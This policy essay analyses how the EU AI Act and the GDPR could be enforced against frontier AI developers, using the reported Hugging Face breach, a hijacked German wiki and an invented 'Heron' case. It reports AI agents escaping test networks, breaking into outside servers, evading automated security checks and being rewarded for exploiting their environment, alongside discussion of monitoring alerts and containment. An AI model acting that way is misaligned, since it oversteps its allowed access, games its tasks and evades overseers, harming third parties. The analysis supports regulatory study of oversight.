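The Commission may be able to use the escape as evidence of a breach without treating the escape itself as one. OpenAI and Anthropic have other models on the European market, and must assess the risks of those models and keep them secure. Each company probably uses many of the same people, safeguards and procedures for all its models, so an escape is evidence about how well it meets these duties. Bloomberg's sources described a related theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is the Commission's strongest position because it leaves the exemption intact. The Commission would still have to connect a fault in a private test to a model that customers could use.

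OpenAI's own conduct is weak evidence against the narrow reading. Euractiv reported that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. OpenAI may have done so out of caution, without accepting that it had to, but the notification suggests that its lawyers did not consider the Act obviously irrelevant.

### Who checks the answers?

The AI Office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Ireland's DPC has about twice as many staff as the whole Office.

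The AI Office is stronger than the comparison suggests in one respect. It supervises a few dozen companies and does not have to answer tens of thousands of complaints from the public, so it can concentrate on a few developers. It can also call on the 60 members of its scientific panel, appoint other independent experts, and consult its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. However, most panel members have other jobs, and AI changes faster than advertising or shop cameras.

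Verifying a developer's answers may be harder than obtaining them. In November, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell in writing to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, the letter argues that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing power developers use and how their models perform in evaluations. It also asks the Commission to follow its requests, if necessary, with every further step the law provides, up to fines and removing a model from the market.

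The Commission already has much of the legal power the groups want, since it may demand a model's weights and test the model. The groups are mostly asking for the staff and technical means to use that power. Their concern is reasonable. In the Temu case, testers could check the company's claims by buying a toy, but no outsider can sample the private tests inside an AI company. The public learned of the summer's breaches through the developers' disclosures, and Euronews reported that members of the scientific panel feared many incidents may go unreported.

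### California's lawsuit

California took a different legal route, suing OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A legal nonprofit had already brought a separate case in San Francisco, arguing that the breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the nonprofit's suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny.

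A Californian court will not have to decide whether OpenAI had placed a model on the European market, so the exemption that troubles the Commission is not at issue. The state alleges something closer to ordinary carelessness, that OpenAI should have seen the danger and done more to prevent it. SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a statutory duty of that kind on frontier developers.

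The Commission's AI Office can ask a developer to explain its safeguards before anyone is hurt, and can discuss improvements without accusing it of anything, whereas California is suing to have a court judge safeguards that have already failed. Other developers could learn a good deal from a ruling about what they should have foreseen, but OpenAI will contest the case, and if it settles there will be no ruling.

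## Which GDPR lessons apply to frontier AI, and which do not?

The AI Act's drafters had six years of GDPR enforcement to learn from, and their rules for general-purpose models avoid some of its problems but keep others. The worst harms these rules target have not happened, so nobody can file a complaint about them, a difficulty that data protection authorities seldom faced.

### Six weaknesses of the GDPR

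| Weakness | Example from the GDPR record | Effect of the AI Act's model rules |
|---|---|---|
| Split competence | A Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine because Ireland had become the lead authority | Remove it |
| Late guidance | The EDPB still had no final guidelines on legitimate interests after 95 months | Reduce it |
| Fault requirement | Amazon's €746 million fine fell partly because Luxembourg's authority had not analysed fault | Keep it |
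| Long appeals | Ireland had collected about 0.5% of its fines by April 2026 | Reduce it a little |
| Small staffs | Ireland's authority had 295 staff and 16,160 new cases in 2025 | Keep it in another form |
| Formal compliance | Over two-thirds of the sites in a six-year study of consent banners still had no reject button in 2024 | Probably worsen it |

The clearest improvement on the GDPR is in settling which regulator has jurisdiction. The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, so a developer cannot change its regulator by opening a subsidiary in another country. Zhou expects this central enforcement to be more efficient than the GDPR's national system. Regulators still divide authority by subject, though. If an escaped AI agent copied customers' names, a data protection authority could investigate the leak while the AI Office investigated the model, and the two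 might judge the same safeguards differently.

Guidance also came much earlier. Developers had the Code of Practice before their duties began, and the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until the duties had applied for a year (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). But the Code needs explaining too, even on who is responsible for a risk, which is much easier to decide than how much risk is acceptable. On 28 October 2026, more than fifteen months after the Code's publication, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* set out how to read the commitment on who inside a company manages systemic risk. It distinguishes between overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, and it includes a checklist.

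Like the GDPR, Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires intent or negligence for a fine, even when a developer withholds information or refuses access to a model. Negligence may be harder to prove than under the GDPR because frontier AI safety practices are still unsettled, so a developer can more easily argue that a careful competitor would have done the same.

Appeals should involve fewer courts, because a developer would go straight to the EU courts, without the parallel national case that WhatsApp faced. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a challenge does not suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension, whereas an Irish fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. However, the Commission often accepts a bank guarantee instead of immediate payment, and the judges would still have no time limit for ruling.

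The AI Office supervises few companies, so a lack of expertise limits it more than a lack of staff. Its staff have to read each developer's answers about Article 55 and judge whether the safeguards are good or only well described.

Formal compliance is the weakness most likely to get worse. It has already appeared under the more specific duty to publish a summary of training data. When the Commission's powers began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found obvious gaps in the published summaries. Most providers disclosed that they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so readers could not work out which pages the model had learned from. Outsiders could spot that omission, but they are much less likely to spot one in a safety framework when the same company writes the framework, runs the tests and reports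 the results.

### Harm that has not happened yet

A person whose medical file leaks may notice and complain, and the firm usually has records that an inspector can examine. But when the risk is that a model might help start an epidemic in two years, there is no victim yet to complain.

Regulators can also learn little about a rare risk from a clean record. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The careless developer has a roughly 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99% for the careful one. A regulator who waited for harm would probably see no difference between them in that decade, although the careless developer's annual risk was ten times as high.

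Near misses are therefore the best evidence available, but the Code handles them poorly because its reporting deadlines depend mostly on harm or a serious security breach. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although nothing had been stolen and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no concrete consequences.

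A fine after a catastrophe would come too late and might be small compared with the damage. But the Commission does not have to wait for the damage, and the GDPR record is encouraging on this point. The authorities that fined PwC and Deutsche Wohnen did not have to show that anyone had gained unauthorised access to data. A regulator can likewise judge a developer's precautions without proof of harm, provided it can find out what they were.

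### An invented case

Suppose a developer sells a model called Heron in the EU and has signed the Code. In March 2027 its engineers test an unreleased version by setting it hacking exercises inside a sealed network. On 1 March the model finds a flaw in the network and reaches the internet. A monitoring tool raises an alert on 3 March, but the engineer on call lets the test continue. On 12 March the model breaks into the servers of a French hospital supplier while looking for the answers to its exercises. The developer discovers this a week later and tells the AI Office.

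The Commission alleges that the developer failed to mitigate the risk of a model acting outside its test environment, a failure that would breach Article 55(1)(b). The Commission has to establish each of the following points.

| What the Commission must establish | Evidence it needs | The developer's best defence |
|---|---|---|
| The Act applied | Release records, and logs showing whether staff already used the new version for ordinary work | The test preceded any release, so the research exemption covers it |
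| The risk was systemic | Tests of whether weaker models could have escaped, and estimates of how far such attacks could spread | An older model could have used the same flaw, and it harmed one company |
| The mitigation was inadequate | The network's design, the alert, the reasons for continuing, and other developers' practice | The law requires mitigation, and no safeguard stops every escape |
| The developer was at fault | Messages and logs showing who knew what on 3 March | The alert looked like one of many false alarms |
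| The fine was proportionate | Preliminary findings, the developer's reply and reasons for the amount | A milder measure would have been enough |

The first point is the hardest. If engineers at a European office had been using the new version to write code since February, the Commission could argue, in line with Apollo Research, that this internal use had ended the exemption. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) would support this argument, because it states that the exception for models used in purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. But if the new version had only been tested, the exemption would probably still apply.

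The Commission would then have to build its case on the version of Heron already on sale. It could argue that the same network, monitoring tool and on-call staff protected both versions, so their failure in March revealed a weakness in how the developer managed Heron's risks. If this was still unclear from the developer's documents, the Commission could test under Article 92 of the EU AI Act whether the released version could escape from a copy of the network.

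The developer's reply about the single victim does not settle whether the risk was systemic. The EU AI Act's definition includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so the Commission may ask what the model could have done to other companies. The developer has a stronger defence if an older model could also have escaped, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Commission would need to run older models through the same exercises, and would lose this point if they escaped as easily.

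The break-in alone would not prove that the mitigation was inadequate, and the developer would surely cite the ruling on Bulgaria's revenue agency to argue this. The Commission should therefore name a measure the developer could have taken, such as stopping the test on 3 March. That would have been easy and would have prevented the break-in on 12 March, whereas the Commission could spend months arguing about the best design for a sealed network.

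Proving fault would depend on how the people who saw the alert understood it. OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face breach contains such evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* recounts that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. The agents later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings, but OpenAI conceded only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

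A developer accused of negligence can reasonably argue that a warning was clear only in hindsight. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, that a warning sign is of little practical use if it appears across millions of records of agents' work, because staff cannot tell which cases matter. The developer of Heron could use its alert history to show that the tool had raised hundreds of false alerts that month. The Commission would answer that this alert reported contact with the internet, which should never happen in a sealed test. Its answer would be stronger still if the developer had made the problem worse. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and a developer that knew this about Heron would struggle to claim that an escape surprised it.

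The developer would hold almost all of this evidence. The Commission would need the agent's traces, which record its steps, along with staff messages and a saved copy of the tested version. It would have to ask for them early, before routine deletion or further training removed them. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agent traces, although publication could expose working attack methods.

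### When the developer breaks its own framework

Now suppose the developer's safety framework had promised to stop any test within an hour of an alert that a model had reached the internet. Breaking that promise would change much of the case. It would not automatically breach the AI Act, though, because a company may promise more than the law requires, and it would not bring an exempt test within the Act.

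The Commission would no longer have to persuade a court that stopping was a reasonable precaution, because the developer had already judged it to be one. The argument about false alarms would also be much weaker, because the framework already specified how staff should handle an uncertain alert. Under the GDPR, the EDPB treats a failure to follow an existing policy as a sign of negligence, and EU judges could easily reason the same way here. A developer that continued past its own stopping point would also have to explain when and why it had changed its mind about the acceptable risk.

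The Commission could then probably prove poor mitigation and negligence, and the developer's lawyers would focus on the research exemption. Under California's SB 53, the broken promise could itself be a violation.

This gives developers a reason to write vague promises, because "We will respond appropriately to alerts" is much harder to break than "we will stop within an hour". If the Commission only penalises companies for breaking precise commitments, they will make fewer of them. It can counter this by treating a vague framework as inadequate when it first reads it, before any incident.

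### Eleven days of revenue

The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about eleven days of revenue. Article 101 bases this on turnover in the preceding financial year, so if a company's revenue has since tripled, the maximum is less than four days of current revenue.

Whether that deters a developer depends on what it gains from the breach. Suppose that a new model would raise revenue by 20% and that proper containment tests would delay it by four weeks. The delay would cost 28 × 0.2 = 5.6 days of revenue. The maximum fine is nearly twice as much, but it would outweigh the delay only if the developer saw at least a 51% chance of paying it. No developer has yet paid a fine under these rules, and the first one could take years, so a company that cared only about money would skip the tests.

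Real companies also care about lawsuits, their reputation and perhaps the people they might hurt. But competition discourages delay, since customers who leave in the meantime may not come back. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reports that Brussels has warned that fierce competition is pushing powerful models out without sufficient safety testing. Competition is the strongest reason to doubt that fines can change the behaviour of firms in a race, because a developer that expects a rival to release next month may lose more by waiting than by paying a fine.

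The doubt is weaker if the Commission enforces the duty against every competitor at about the same time, because a developer loses much less from a delay when its rivals have to run the same tests. Prompt and even enforcement may therefore matter more than a higher maximum fine, although it would reach only developers that want to sell in Europe.

### Fifteen doublings

The time a case takes further reduces the effect of a fine. In November 2026, METR estimated that the length of software tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the number of doublings during an earlier case would be its length in months divided by 3.6.

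| Case | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, from ban to return | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Temu, from opening to fine | 19 | 5 | 39 times |
| WhatsApp, from inquiry to fine | 33 | 9 | 570 times |
| Facebook and Instagram, from complaint to fine | 55 | 15 | 40,000 times |

These figures are only an illustration. Nobody knows whether the pace will last, and a model that handles tasks 40,000 times as long would not be 40,000 times as dangerous. Still, a decision that arrived after fifteen doublings would concern safeguards designed for a very different technology.

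The Commission can partly avoid rulings that are outdated by the time they become final if it chooses its charges carefully. By then, a ruling that a company must stop a test when the model escapes its test environment would probably still be useful, while a ruling that a particular filter was too weak would not. Similarly, the GDPR finding that a firm must justify its use of data before it starts has stayed useful longer than any view about a particular screen shown to users.

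### Do broad laws age faster than specific ones?

*Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (G'sell, 2025) argues that when technology changes quickly, comprehensive laws built on broad principles risk becoming obsolete within a few years. Its main example is the GDPR, which the EU adopted before generative AI existed. A developer can't realistically obtain consent from the millions of people whose data it scrapes. It can't reliably stop a chatbot from inventing facts about someone, as when ChatGPT allegedly accused a Norwegian man of murdering two of his children. And it can't easily remove one person's data from a trained model without discarding the model and training another.

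G'sell is right that the GDPR fits these systems badly, but not all her examples count against broad wording. Consent must be specific and informed, and erasure is a defined right that assumes a firm can find the data, so both are among the GDPR's more precise requirements. Developers actually rely on legitimate interests, an open-ended test that the EDPB could extend to AI training without new legislation. The accuracy principle is also flexible, since it requires "every reasonable step" rather than error-free output. The broad wording can still be applied to AI because it leaves a great deal undecided, and G'sell objects to that uncertainty.

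Schuett and colleagues, who would start with principles and add rules later, give the opposite warning, that specific rules "can quickly become outdated" and encourage box-ticking. The AI Act's short history supports them. Its duty to mitigate systemic risk can cover an escaping agent without rewording, while two more specific provisions, the computing threshold and the rule that duties begin when a model goes on the market, already look dated. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, attributes the problem with the market rule to legislators who pictured a finished, static model. The summer's incidents involved models still in development.

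Their plan assumes that someone will write the new rules in time. G'sell gives the AI Act some credit here because the AI Office and its scientific panel can adapt how the law works in practice, but she doubts such bodies are enough. The panel met about loss of control within three months of the summer's disclosures, which is very fast by GDPR standards. It can advise the Commission on what "mitigate" requires, but only legislators can rewrite the research exemption.

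### Specific duties under the broad one

The simplest remedy is to add precise duties wherever the right conduct is already clear. Rules could require developers to stop a test once a model has demonstrably escaped, keep the traces for a fixed period, and report every escape within days, whether or not it did harm. The GDPR record supports this approach. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks when the Garante gave it a list of required changes, and Meta offered a less personalised service only when a more specific law required an alternative.

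Küsters suggests that the Commission use the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism to clarify how developers should report incidents during pre-release testing. The Code would be the quickest, since signatories can accept a reporting duty voluntarily. But it could not bind Meta, which has not signed it, and neither the Code nor guidance can extend the Act to activity it exempts. A reliable duty for unreleased models therefore requires amending the Act.

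Precise duties would also encourage developers to do only what those duties require. That is a reason to keep the broad duty above them, so that a developer that reported its escapes on time would still have to explain why they kept happening.

### Interim orders

Orders have changed AI products much faster than fines have, and the Commission has begun to threaten such orders. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Losing access to European customers for two weeks could cost a developer more than the maximum fine if those customers provided most of its revenue, and the loss would begin at once.

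But such orders work much better against released models than against unreleased ones. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model's availability on the market, and an unreleased model is not on the market. The Commission could threaten to restrict the developer's released models instead, if it could show that they shared the same weakness. It would also have to learn of the danger in time. If a model had already been stolen, a recall would not remove the thief's copies.

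### Outside verification

The main difference from the GDPR is that AI developers hold nearly all the evidence, which outside checks would address. American states have gone further here than the EU. According to Huxiu, Illinois has made development itself a trigger for regulation, and state laws reach the training process indirectly by requiring assessments of internal use and annual third-party audits. Annual audits would still be slow, because at the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would double more than three times between them.

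Outsiders can find things a company's own account might leave out. METR and the research group Redwood Research independently assessed the Hugging Face breach and found that the agents had evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid people. A developer could use that finding to decide where to put human reviewers. However, an auditor that depends on the developer for access or future work has reason to soften its criticism, so a regulator should choose the auditor or at least be able to reject one.

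Küsters proposes a model from aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft. Such an investigator would look for causes and leave blame to others, and might get franker answers from engineers than the Commission could while preparing a fine. The investigator would still depend on someone reporting the incident. The Commission's whistleblower channel helps with that, if informants trust it. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), which concerns draft procedures for a neighbouring part of the Act, asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

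### Conditions before release

The most demanding remedy would require developers to present a safety case and get a regulator's approval before they release a model. Signatories to the Code already give the AI Office a report at release, but they do not need its approval. If they did, any delay would cost the developer money instead of prolonging the public's exposure to the model. Italy's ban on ChatGPT had a similar effect once it was in place.

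Requiring approval before release would strain the AI Office's small evaluation team, which could delay releases or approve models it lacked time to examine. The team could also block a useful model or give false reassurance about a dangerous one. Developers might release models outside the EU first, leaving Europeans without the product but still exposed to attacks by people who had it.

Conditions on release would also not have prevented the summer's escapes, which happened during tests. To prevent those, a condition would have to apply earlier, for instance before a developer gives a highly capable agent hacking tools or any route to an outside network. An independent tester could first try to break out of the test environment. That is a narrower job than judging whether a whole model is safe, and a small regulator could more realistically supervise it.
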